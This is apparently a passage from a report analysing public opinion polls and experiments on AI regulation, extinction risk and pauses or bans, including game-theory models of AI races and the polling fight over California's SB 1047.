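None of these questions asked respondents to give up anything themselves. To estimate how much people value a cleaner river, economists ask each person whether they would pay a particular sum for it, and vary the sum at random. A pollster could similarly ask whether people would accept a pause if it raised their bills by $10 or $50 a month, or delayed a treatment for a disease in their family by two years or ten. Support at each amount or length of delay would show how much of the 48 percent is firm.

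### Letting the features vary at random

A forced choice between two complete policies shows which one people prefer, but not why. Someone who chooses safety rules from the government over innovation rules from technology companies may care about safety or may distrust companies. A conjoint experiment separates these reasons by combining policy features at random. Safety then appears equally often with government and with companies, so if proposals aimed at safety win more often, safety must be the cause.

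Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals for regulating AI varied in three ways: whether they aimed to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Participants compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading about the benefits and risks of AI in each area. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

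Asking about a measure on its own can make almost any proposal look popular. In the ratings, even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. People's choices between proposals were more informative. Proposals that aimed at safety won roughly 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those that aimed at innovation, a difference of about 12 percentage points. Putting the government in charge and regulating internationally also helped, but only about a quarter as much.

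The 12 points understate how often people preferred safety when they had to choose. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so one of them had to win and the other to lose whatever people thought of it. Such pairs pull both averages towards 50 percent. In the remaining 57 percent of pairs, safety must have won about 60 percent of the time to produce the overall figure:

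0.43 × 50 + 0.57 × 60.5 ≈ 56.

That preference is clear, but well below the 77 percent in the Axios poll. One reason may be that "strengthening technological innovation" sounds good, whereas the fast option in the Axios poll included mistakes. Careless answers also push the result towards 50 percent. Only 61 percent of participants passed a difficult attention check, in which they had to ignore a question about their news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences.

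| Country | Purpose | Authors | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
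| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

China also leaned towards safety, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The last column may matter most for a pause or a ban, which might do little if only one of the leading countries joined. China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries whose people did not favour international rules. Americans had no clear preference, so they may not be much of an obstacle. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, but they might still accept a treaty their own government had negotiated.

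People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly favoured safety over innovation, but being on the left or the right made little difference. Well-educated, well-paid people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Politicians and senior officials mostly belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much the public wants safety.

The study covers countries that American polls leave out, but it recruited participants through online panels, which few people with little schooling join. To correct for this, the weighting counts some participants in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom as heavily as 16 or 17 average ones, so a few people's answers can move the results there. The more serious limitation for judging AI policy is that "harms" at work, in policing and in war need not include extinction or disempowerment. Participants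 also could not choose a ban, a pause or no regulation, so the experiment shows what people want rules to achieve and who should make them, but not how strict they should be.

### The principle–implementation gap

Survey researchers studying racial attitudes were the first to notice that people can support a principle but oppose measures to carry it out. In 1942, about a third of white Americans said that black and white children should go to the same schools. By the early 1980s, about nine in ten did. But white support for having the federal government ensure this fell from a little under half in the mid-1960s to about a quarter by the late 1970s. Howard Schuman, Charlotte Steeh and Lawrence Bobo brought these trends together in *Racial Attitudes in America* (1985). Mary Jackman had shown in 1978 that educated white people were much more likely than other white people to endorse integration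 in principle, but hardly more likely to want the government to bring it about.

Researchers called this the principle–implementation gap and disagreed about what caused it. Some thought the endorsements were insincere, because people had learned which answer was respectable. Others thought that many white Americans sincerely believed in integration but disliked federal power, or objected to particular methods, such as busing their children to distant schools. The gap is consistent with both explanations, but whichever is right, nobody could have predicted support for enforcement from support for the principle.

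The AI Policy Institute's survey is the best place to look for such a gap on AI, because the same people answered questions about both principles and measures. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. People readily agree with statements like these, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

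| Measure | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards, if the alternative is no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A temporary ban, if the alternative is no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| A temporary ban, if the alternative is standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

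There is little sign of a gap for standards and safety tests. Support for tests is 13 points lower than agreement that Congress should act, but opposition is only 6 points higher, at 13 percent instead of 7. Most of the drop in support comes from people who are unsure, which is understandable because respondents had just read arguments from both sides about a bill they had probably never heard of.

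At least 61 percent of voters (82 minus 21) agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI before they can control it, but did not choose the ban over standards. These answers can be consistent. The ban would also make companies wait for proof of safety, but it would start sooner because it applies to anything more powerful than today's AI. Some respondents may think today's AI is still far from smarter than humans. The standards also promised to keep AI under human control.

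The comparison with school integration makes it look less likely that people are only pretending to care about the danger from AI. When asked whether the federal government should enforce integration or leave the matter alone, most white Americans rejected enforcement. In the closest equivalent for AI, a choice between a ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. People who were pretending could have chosen no regulation or said they weren't sure.

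Opinion on international standards is closer to the older pattern. About a quarter of voters opposed them, twice as many as opposed safety tests at home. The question included a warning that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies while China continued without restrictions. Republicans favoured the standards by only 49 to 33 percent, although 82 percent of them had agreed that Congress should address the loss of control. In a Fox News poll the month before, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Many Republicans apparently want AI kept under control but don't want to work with other countries to do it, much as many white Americans may have wanted integration but not wanted the federal government to bring it about. Since an AI built abroad could also escape human control,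 this reluctance could block measures needed to prevent that.

### Choosing the mildest measure that seems sufficient

Support for a ban may have fallen because people decide how much protection they want, then choose the least burdensome measure that seems to provide it. This is a simpler explanation than a gap between principle and practice. If so, more people would consider a ban if the milder measures were never adopted.

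People who reason this way should prefer a ban to nothing, and standards to a ban if they believe the standards will work, as the voters in the institute's survey did. They should also be less willing to give up a ban when the milder measure doesn't address their concerns. The survey's questions about data centres offer a rough test. Safeguards for the AI inside a data centre do nothing about noise or electricity bills, so many neighbours should still want to keep the data centre out. When the institute added safeguards to the alternative, support for banning a local data centre fell by 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI.

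A general dislike of bans would not explain this difference, and there is other evidence against such a dislike. In its 2025 survey, the University of Maryland found that a bipartisan majority supported an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Steven Kull, who directs the programme behind the survey, says that the public is wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". Perhaps people accept a ban more readily when it covers a narrow, frightening use of a technology than when it stops the technology from improving.

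People may also have chosen standards because they were the middle option. Shoppers who see a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive camera often buy the mid-priced one without working out which features they need. If the institute asked its three questions in the order it published them, respondents had already seen all three policies when they compared standards with a ban. Standards would then have looked moderate, even to respondents who hadn't thought about how well they would work.

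If people choose the mildest sufficient measure, their answers depend on which measures they think would suffice, a technical judgement that most of them are not equipped to make. The 66 percent who preferred standards may have been just as worried about extinction as the 21 percent who preferred the ban, but more confident that companies can do what the law requires. Many engineers at AI companies would share that confidence, but MIRI's scientists would dispute it.

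A new conjoint experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would ask people to choose among standards, a pause and a ban. For each option, it would randomly vary how much independent experts expected it to reduce the risk of losing control, how long it would last, what it would cost and whether China had agreed to it. If people want the mildest measure that would work, many should switch to the ban when they read that standards would probably fail. If they still chose standards, even when the ban cost little and China had joined, they would be unwilling to go as far as a ban to keep AI under control, and better arguments about safety would not change that.

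## Testing whether accepting the goal changes views of the means

Campaigners who establish that someone wants to prevent human extinction or disempowerment by AI usually then ask what that person would do about it. The classic reason to expect an answer comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that rational people who will an end also will whatever means are indispensable to it and within their power. For example, someone who intends to run a marathon, and knows they can't do it without months of training, must also intend to train.

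Kant's principle leaves open what people should do if they find the means unbearable. The philosopher John Broome reads it as forbidding the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. Philosophers call this the wide-scope reading, because the requirement covers the whole combination. The runner can comply by training, by giving up the marathon, or by learning that training isn't necessary. On the narrow-scope reading, anyone who intends an end and believes a means is necessary for it must intend the means. Reason would then, oddly, require a man who intends to poison his uncle to buy the poison.

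Suppose Karin, the invented bus driver, became convinced that only a halt to AI development could rule out extinction. On Broome's reading, she could still consistently oppose the halt if she settled for making extinction less likely. This is less callous than it sounds, because people can want an outcome without intending to secure it whatever it takes. Nearly everyone wants no child ever to die under a car, but hardly anyone supports a national speed limit of 10 miles per hour, which would come close to achieving that.

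Kant's principle also applies only to necessary means, and people who share the goal disagree about what is necessary. MIRI's scientists think humanity must not build smarter-than-human AI, while Sam Altman evidently thinks less drastic measures would be enough. Most proposed measures, such as safety tests, might reduce the risk without removing it, so people have to decide whether the reduction justifies the drawbacks.

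### What a measure is worth

Let L be the loss from a catastrophe, d the amount by which a measure reduces its probability, and c the cost of the measure, in the same units as L. The measure is worth adopting if

d × L > c.

Two hypothetical people, Amara and Jonas, agree exactly on L. Amara puts the risk at 1 percent and thinks the measure would cut it by a tenth, so her d is 0.001. Jonas puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks the measure would halve it, so his d is 0.1. He should therefore accept a cost 100 times as high as she should. If they count only the 8 billion people alive today, the measure saves 8 million lives on average by her estimate and 800 million by his.

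Their disagreement about the risk accounts for a factor of 20, and their disagreement about how much the measure would reduce it accounts for a factor of 5. If Jonas persuaded Amara that the risk was 20 percent, but she still expected the measure to cut it by only a tenth, her d would rise to 0.02. Jonas would still accept five times the cost that she would, and campaigning only about the danger can't close that remaining gap.

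People choosing between two measures have to weigh the extra protection one offers against its extra burdens. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most voters chose standards over a ban. Someone who expects standards to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points and a ban to reduce it by 5 has to decide whether one more point justifies the ban's additional burdens.

A large L strengthens the case for a pause only if d is positive. With Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, even Amara's 0.001 amounts to ten trillion lives. But if Amara believed that a pause would let a less careful country take the lead and raise the risk from 1 to 1.1 percent, d would be negative, and a larger L would make the pause look worse.

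A measure can also create new catastrophic risks. Enforcing a worldwide ban might mean threatening a nuclear power that broke it, or creating an authority that could inspect every computer on Earth and might never give up that power. If a ban reduced the risk from AI by 2 percentage points but added 3 points to the risk of something equally bad, it would fail the test no matter how large L was.

Other people reject some measures on principle. Someone may refuse to murder a researcher to delay AI by a year because they think murder is wrong even when it would prevent something worse. A libertarian may hold that governments have no right to forbid research that has not yet harmed anybody.

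Even people who weigh costs tend to overlook some of them. *Side effects may include* reports an experiment in which people rated a policy lower after thinking of its possible consequences. Ratings dropped in all seven policy areas, and the researchers found no sign that education or a habit of reflection protected against this. They had written most of the policies themselves, which could have affected the size of the drop. If the same happens with AI, support for a pause could fall as people think about what it would involve, even if they remain just as afraid of extinction.

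### People who see danger tend to want stricter rules

If people reason roughly this way, those who consider AI more dangerous should generally support stronger measures. Surveys find such a link. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model that estimates how probable one answer is given another. Among people who thought existing AI rules were not strict enough, about 60 percent were strongly concerned that AI could become uncontrollable, compared with 29 percent of those who thought the rules were appropriate.

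Fear of losing control may have led people to want stricter rules. But people who already favoured regulation may also have been more inclined to believe in a danger that would justify it. Or both views may come from a general unease about technology. The same data give some support to this last explanation, since people who strongly agreed that AI spreads misinformation had a 56 percent probability of fearing that it could become uncontrollable. Misinformation does little to make AI harder to control, so a broader distrust may explain both answers.

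Many people also support regulation in principle even if they think current rules are too strict. In the same study, 73 percent of this group supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 93 percent of those who found the rules too lax.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk, considered together, predict support for slowing AI development and for banning certain advanced systems. Including trust is sensible because someone who distrusts AI companies may both expect a disaster and want the government to restrain those companies. But researchers can adjust only for influences they have measured, and a survey that questions people once can't show which of their opinions came first.

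### The Harvard event

Researchers can learn more by trying to change what people believe about the danger. Kestin and Soares did this at their Harvard event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and Kestin then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

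Agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93 to 96 percent, a net gain of two people among the 89 who answered both before and after. The largest possible gain was six people, because everyone else had already agreed beforehand.

The audience's estimates of the danger changed more, with the average probability of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment rising from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Thirty-five people changed their answers, 29 of them upwards. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, but two people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade.

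In the model, even the average increase is modest. If people's estimate of the risk rises from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and they expect a measure to remove the same fraction of it as before, d rises by about 13 percent. They should then accept a cost about 13 percent higher, which would change their minds only about measures they already nearly supported.

Kestin and Soares didn't ask about any policy, so their survey can't show whether anyone became more willing to support a pause or a ban. In the question about probability, they told people to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers therefore measured how dangerous respondents thought AI would be without intervention, not how much they thought intervention would help.

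Everyone in the audience had also chosen to attend, including those who knew little about the subject. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 129 answered the survey beforehand. Forty of these did not answer it afterwards, and they may have been less impressed than those who did. Some who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Without a comparison group that heard a different talk, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments.

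### Experiments that measure support for policies

A better test would randomly assign people to read either an argument about extinction or something unrelated, then ask all of them about particular measures. Few researchers seem to have done this. An experiment with 1,200 Americans came close by comparing fearful and hopeful appeals about existential risk from AI with a control condition. The fearful appeal raised people's estimate of the danger the most, but the hopeful one raised support for regulating AI the most and made people think regulation would be more effective. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause.

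These results fit the model well. Fear mainly raised people's estimate of the risk, while hope also raised their estimate of what regulation could do about it, and d depends on both estimates. Campaigners seeking support for a measure may therefore need to explain both why people should be afraid and why the measure would work.

Most other large experiments on AI opinion address different questions. Hoes and Gilardi focused on how dangerous people thought AI was. Battiston and colleagues measured demand for government action and whether people signed Change.org petitions, but in connection with jobs. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial from June 2026, randomly assigned people to one of three videos and measured support for regulating AI among other outcomes, but it too is mainly about work, incomes and redistribution.

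Climate change offers far more evidence on whether beliefs about a danger affect support for measures against it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people, some of whom read that scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message reduced misperceptions by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a more accurate answer than about 68 percent of non-readers. But belief in climate change rose by at most 0.10 standard deviations, which puts the average reader above only 54 percent of non-readers. Worry rose by 0.05 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and the message did not directly increase support for public action.

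In 76 experiments in the United States, with about 76,000 participants in total, messages about climate change similarly affected beliefs more than support for policies. The effects were small. Climate Advocacy Lab, a group that advises campaigners, calculates that the average message changes the mind of one in 43 people who see it.

Policy views may be harder to change because they depend on many other beliefs. Someone who becomes more worried about climate change can still think that a carbon tax wouldn't work or would hurt poor families. The same should be true of AI. But the climate messages worked better on people who had not heard them before, and far fewer people have heard the arguments about extinction from AI. The one-in-43 results may therefore underestimate the effect of a good argument about AI, at least the first time people hear it.

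### Solution aversion

People's views of a measure can also influence their views of the danger. They sometimes deny that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution, a tendency known as solution aversion. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, investigated this tendency in four studies, three on environmental issues and one on crime.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a climate policy. Some were given a form of government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 22 percent of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement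 said, compared with 55 percent of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

Democrats may have had no reason to object to either policy. The crime study suggests that people on the left can react the same way when they dislike a solution. When the proposed response to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happened.

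The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If about 30 Republicans read each version of the climate text, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 23 points, so the effect is probably real but could be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. According to Duke University's summary, larger samples would give a clearer picture.

Later research offers only indirect support. Climate Advocacy Lab's digest of persuasion experiments suggests that free-market policies and conservative messengers may be among the better ways to reach conservatives, but no strategy clearly worked best. *Controversy matters* had participants read a newspaper article by an invented scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist gave only information, called for laws to warn the public, or called for laws to regulate the problem. The experiment tested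 how credible the scientist seemed, so it does not replicate Campbell and Kay's test of whether people believe in the problem.

Credibility could still be part of the explanation. A Republican who sees a warning next to a carbon tax may conclude that a left-wing activist wrote it, and so trust it less. This would be a judgement about the source, whereas solution aversion in the strict sense is a mistake, because even if a carbon tax is a terrible idea, that is no evidence about the temperature in 2100. In the model, a high c is a good reason to reject a measure but not to lower one's estimate of the risk.

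Commentators immediately drew practical lessons from the study. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the "solution aversion" response to climate science* (2014) quotes the columnist Andrew Revkin, who blamed environmentalists for mixing scientific messages with their favourite policies, sometimes in a single sentence. Chris Mooney of the *Washington Post* doubted that praising clean energy as a free-market solution would do much to reduce the division over climate change.

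Revkin's criticism would also apply to ControlAI, which warns of extinction on its home page and proposes a ban in the next line. If solution aversion works the same way for AI, the proposal could make people who dislike bans less likely to believe the warning. The extinction statement avoids this problem because it doesn't name a measure.

No experiment appears to have tested solution aversion on extinction risk from AI. Existing polls suggest that solution aversion has not yet had a large effect on Republicans. Trump's and Harris's voters were only 10 points apart on the danger from AI, while in YouGov's poll on the causes of extinction, Democrats and Republicans were 44 points apart on climate change. But the small gap on AI may only mean that most voters don't yet associate the danger with a particular party's solution.

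In a fairly simple test, all participants would read the same evidence that AI could escape human control. A random half would then read about a moratorium enforced by the government, and the rest about safety technology developed by private companies. Everyone would then estimate the danger. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference among Republicans, the researchers would need about 400 Republicans in each group, many times more than Campbell and Kay had. They would also do well to include a solution that many Democrats dislike, such as putting the military in charge of AI laboratories.

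### How policy tools divide legislators

Politicians can agree about a danger and still split along party lines over what to do. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They invited 7,355 and received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Republicans were slightly overrepresented, and because only about 2 percent responded, the participants may have been unusually interested in AI.

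| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33% | 53% |

The parties differed little over whether the risks were serious, but much more over how the government should respond. The remaining 8 percent of Republicans wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of giving the government more staff and expertise on AI. The gap on formal regulation was 29 points. Because there were so few participants, the true gap could be as small as 12 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

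Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state laws through the legislature. In 2019, Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to ask for their consent. It had bipartisan support. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. A group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it contained no penalties and a Republican supporter had described it as merely "dipping our toe in the water".

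Idaho legislators reached agreement on a 2019 bill by changing both the problem it addressed and the remedy it required. The bill originally required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of bias. Some opponents denied that the software was biased, and others doubted that anyone could prove it either way. The sponsor, a Republican, then shifted his argument to transparency, and the bill passed unanimously once it required only that the public be able to inspect the software's documents and data. Some legislators questioned the problem while opposing the remedy, which fits solution aversion, but they may also have honestly disagreed about the facts.

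Colorado's experience shows that Republicans don't always reject strict rules. In 2021, a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, with insurance associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, the state stopped police and public schools from buying facial recognition for a time, and more Republicans voted for this stricter measure. Six academics had testified in favour of it. The debate also covered several risks, whereas the insurance debate had centred on racial discrimination, on which the parties already disagreed.

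Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI policy attracts support from both parties most easily when the problem seems new and the remedy is mild. Extinction seems new, because neither party has an established position on it. But a licensing agency or an international treaty would revive old arguments about the size of government and national independence. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild measures may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks down over stricter ones. Their research predates ChatGPT and is about harms such as discrimination, so it can suggest how a debate over extinction might divide the parties, but not whether it will.

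### When a moratorium suits competing states

A country whose voters and legislators supported a moratorium on superintelligence might still refuse to stop while a rival continued. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), using a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

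In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe victory is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0, when winning brings no advantage, to 1, when the winner takes everything. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory, and it plays the same role as L.

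Roussel and colleagues consider two levels of uncertainty. At the lower one, in a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, a pause protects a state much more when its rival pauses too. If both race, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one state pauses alone, its chance of winning drops to 18 percent, while the risk only falls to about 12 percent. But if its rival is already pausing, joining in removes that remaining 12 percent.

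A state has no reason to break a mutual pause if

C ≥ W × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and B measures how much speed racing adds. In this example, P is 0.5, s is 0.85 and B is 1.5, so C must be at least 1.6. C would have to be at least 8.9 for the state to pause even while its rival raced. The table gives both thresholds for equally matched states under the three sets of conditions the paper compares.

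| Conditions | Keeps to a mutual pause if C is at least | Pauses even alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, even if they know it may end in disaster. Above the higher one, both pause. In between, each would pause only if it trusted the other to do so, so diplomacy can determine whether they race or pause. Unequal states can reach a fourth outcome, in which only the stronger one pauses. If it would win nine times out of ten, it pauses even alone once C exceeds about 1, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7.

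These thresholds look low for a catastrophe as bad as extinction. A government that considered extinction ten times as bad as victory was good would pause alone in all three rows. Governments don't behave like this, and one likely reason is that they don't believe the 15 percent figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on expert surveys and keep it fixed while they vary C. If a government put the risk at 1 percent, and racing offered the same advantage in speed, the thresholds in the first row would rise from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 38 and 171. Two governments could therefore agree on how bad extinction would be and still disagree about a moratorium, just as Amara and Jonas might.

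The model's "pause" is also milder than a prohibition. In the formulas, somebody still develops superintelligence when both states pause, and does so without any risk, so the states only wait longer for the full benefits. They would lose more under a moratorium that lasted for decades, or one that ended without anyone knowing how to build superintelligence safely.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments later set up. Much of this shows that people take the danger more seriously, but not that they have changed their view of how bad a catastrophe would be. Governments also haven't all moved in the same direction. Jacobson and colleagues note that the United States has since renamed its AI Safety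 Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and treat this as one sign that the policy landscape is changing.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments consist of people with their own interests. A president who faces an election in two years might reject a moratorium that would benefit the country over twenty years, especially if voters would notice the slower growth but not the disaster the moratorium had prevented.

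## Using public support in a policy argument

People who argue about AI laws often say that society is on their side, but for different purposes. Some use the claim to establish common ground, arguing that everyone wants humanity to survive and stay in charge, so the debate should move on to how to achieve that. Others claim a mandate, meaning that the public has approved a particular measure and its representatives ought to adopt it. A more ambitious use is to shift the burden of proof, so that companies must show a powerful system is safe before they build it, instead of critics having to show it is dangerous.

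### What each argument needs

Appealing to common ground requires the least evidence. If two people debating a law both want to prevent an AI catastrophe, they can discuss the law itself without knowing what the rest of the country thinks. A poll helps mainly when a campaigner is addressing strangers who haven't said what they want. However, both sides have to mean the same thing by their shared goal. Someone who would welcome a voluntary handover to a benevolent AI only partly shares the goal of someone who wants humans in charge permanently.

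To show a public mandate for a measure, a poll has to describe the measure accurately, mention its drawbacks and the main alternative, and question the people whom the decision-maker represents. The opinion should also be fairly stable, or the law may outlast the support for it. Politicians often claim a mandate on weaker evidence. In 2024, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was promoting four AI bills, including one that prohibited certain digital replicas of dead people. KQED quoted her as saying, "The public is there. This is polling at astronomical rates." The same article mentions a Pew poll in which 67 percent of Americans familiar with chatbots worried more that regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. This is good evidence that most of them wanted regulation, but it doesn't show whether they wanted a law about replicas.

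Shifting the burden of proof requires a separate argument about who should carry it. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before they sell it. The company knows the drug best, and patients suffer if the company is wrong. Both reasons also apply to a company that builds powerful AI, and extinction can't be reversed. But an opponent of a ban can answer that it would endanger humanity too, by letting a more reckless country take the lead, so its supporters also have something to prove. Agreement on the goal doesn't settle this dispute, but polls can measure where the public would put the burden. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey agreed that it should fall on the companies.

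### California's SB 1047 and its rival polls

Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers who spent more than $100 million on training an AI model to test it and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Preventing extinction was not the main argument for the bill. KQED quotes Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, as saying that people could support it without finding scenarios of AI killing everyone plausible. The polls on SB 1047 are therefore weak evidence of public support for preventing extinction or disempowerment, but they show how people use polls to claim a mandate.

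Calvin's organisation co-sponsored the bill and paid for a poll in May 2024. According to David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 800 likely voters read a proposal requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" to any that could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. The question contained no argument against the proposal, and 77 percent supported it.

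In August, the California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that only 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill. They had read that "small startup companies" might be fined tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question mentioned no danger from AI, and an earlier question stated that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years.

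Wiener complained that this question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring", according to The American Prospect. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language. The bill did include fines, but a small startup could have faced them only if it had spent $100 million on training a model.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, tried to present both sides of the debate over SB 1047. In AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 1,000 Californians read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents feared red tape and that companies would leave. After critics questioned its polls, AIPI wrote another with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill who was then at the Mercatus Center and now works for OpenAI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results from 1,018 likely voters.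 This time the opponents' case came first and included the argument that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI.

| Poll (2024) | Dangers the question mentioned | For | Against | Share in favour among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | From AI | 77% | not published | |
| AIPI, July | From AI and from the bill | 59% | 20% | 75% |
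| Rosenblatt, August | From the bill | 28% | 46% | 38% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | From AI and from the bill | 62% | 25% | 71% |

Support for the bill in one state over one summer ranged from 28 to 77 percent, depending mostly on which dangers people read about. When they read about both kinds of danger, the result hardly depended on who wrote the question or whose case came first. In early August, AIPI's *Poll* found 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against, or 72 percent support among those who took a side. The joint poll is the best evidence, because an opponent approved the wording before anyone knew the result.

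But support was softer than these figures suggest. In July, 59 percent supported the bill and 22 percent weren't sure, but only 47 percent thought their representatives should vote for it, with 38 percent unsure. After respondents in the joint poll also learned which public figures were on each side, 48 percent sided with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics. A co-sponsor also paid for a national survey. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reports that 80 percent of registered voters wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. Most of these people could not vote for Newsom and would not have lost their jobs if companies had left California.

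The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) cites no poll. He agrees with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and rejects the view that there is no problem to solve. He objects that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argues that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

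Business groups took a similar line. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) calls efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but says that the bill "missed the mark entirely" in how it pursued them. Wiener, Newsom and the Chamber therefore all accepted the broad aim, at least in public, and were already debating the means. Establishing common ground could do no more to help the bill, which still failed.

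Newsom then asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced models. Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which the California Senate said would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The fight over state AI laws

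In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This kind of federal override of state law is called preemption. Supporters said companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China.

Opponents of the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation could cite Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, which reports that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed the ban. Republicans opposed it by 50 to 31 percent. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

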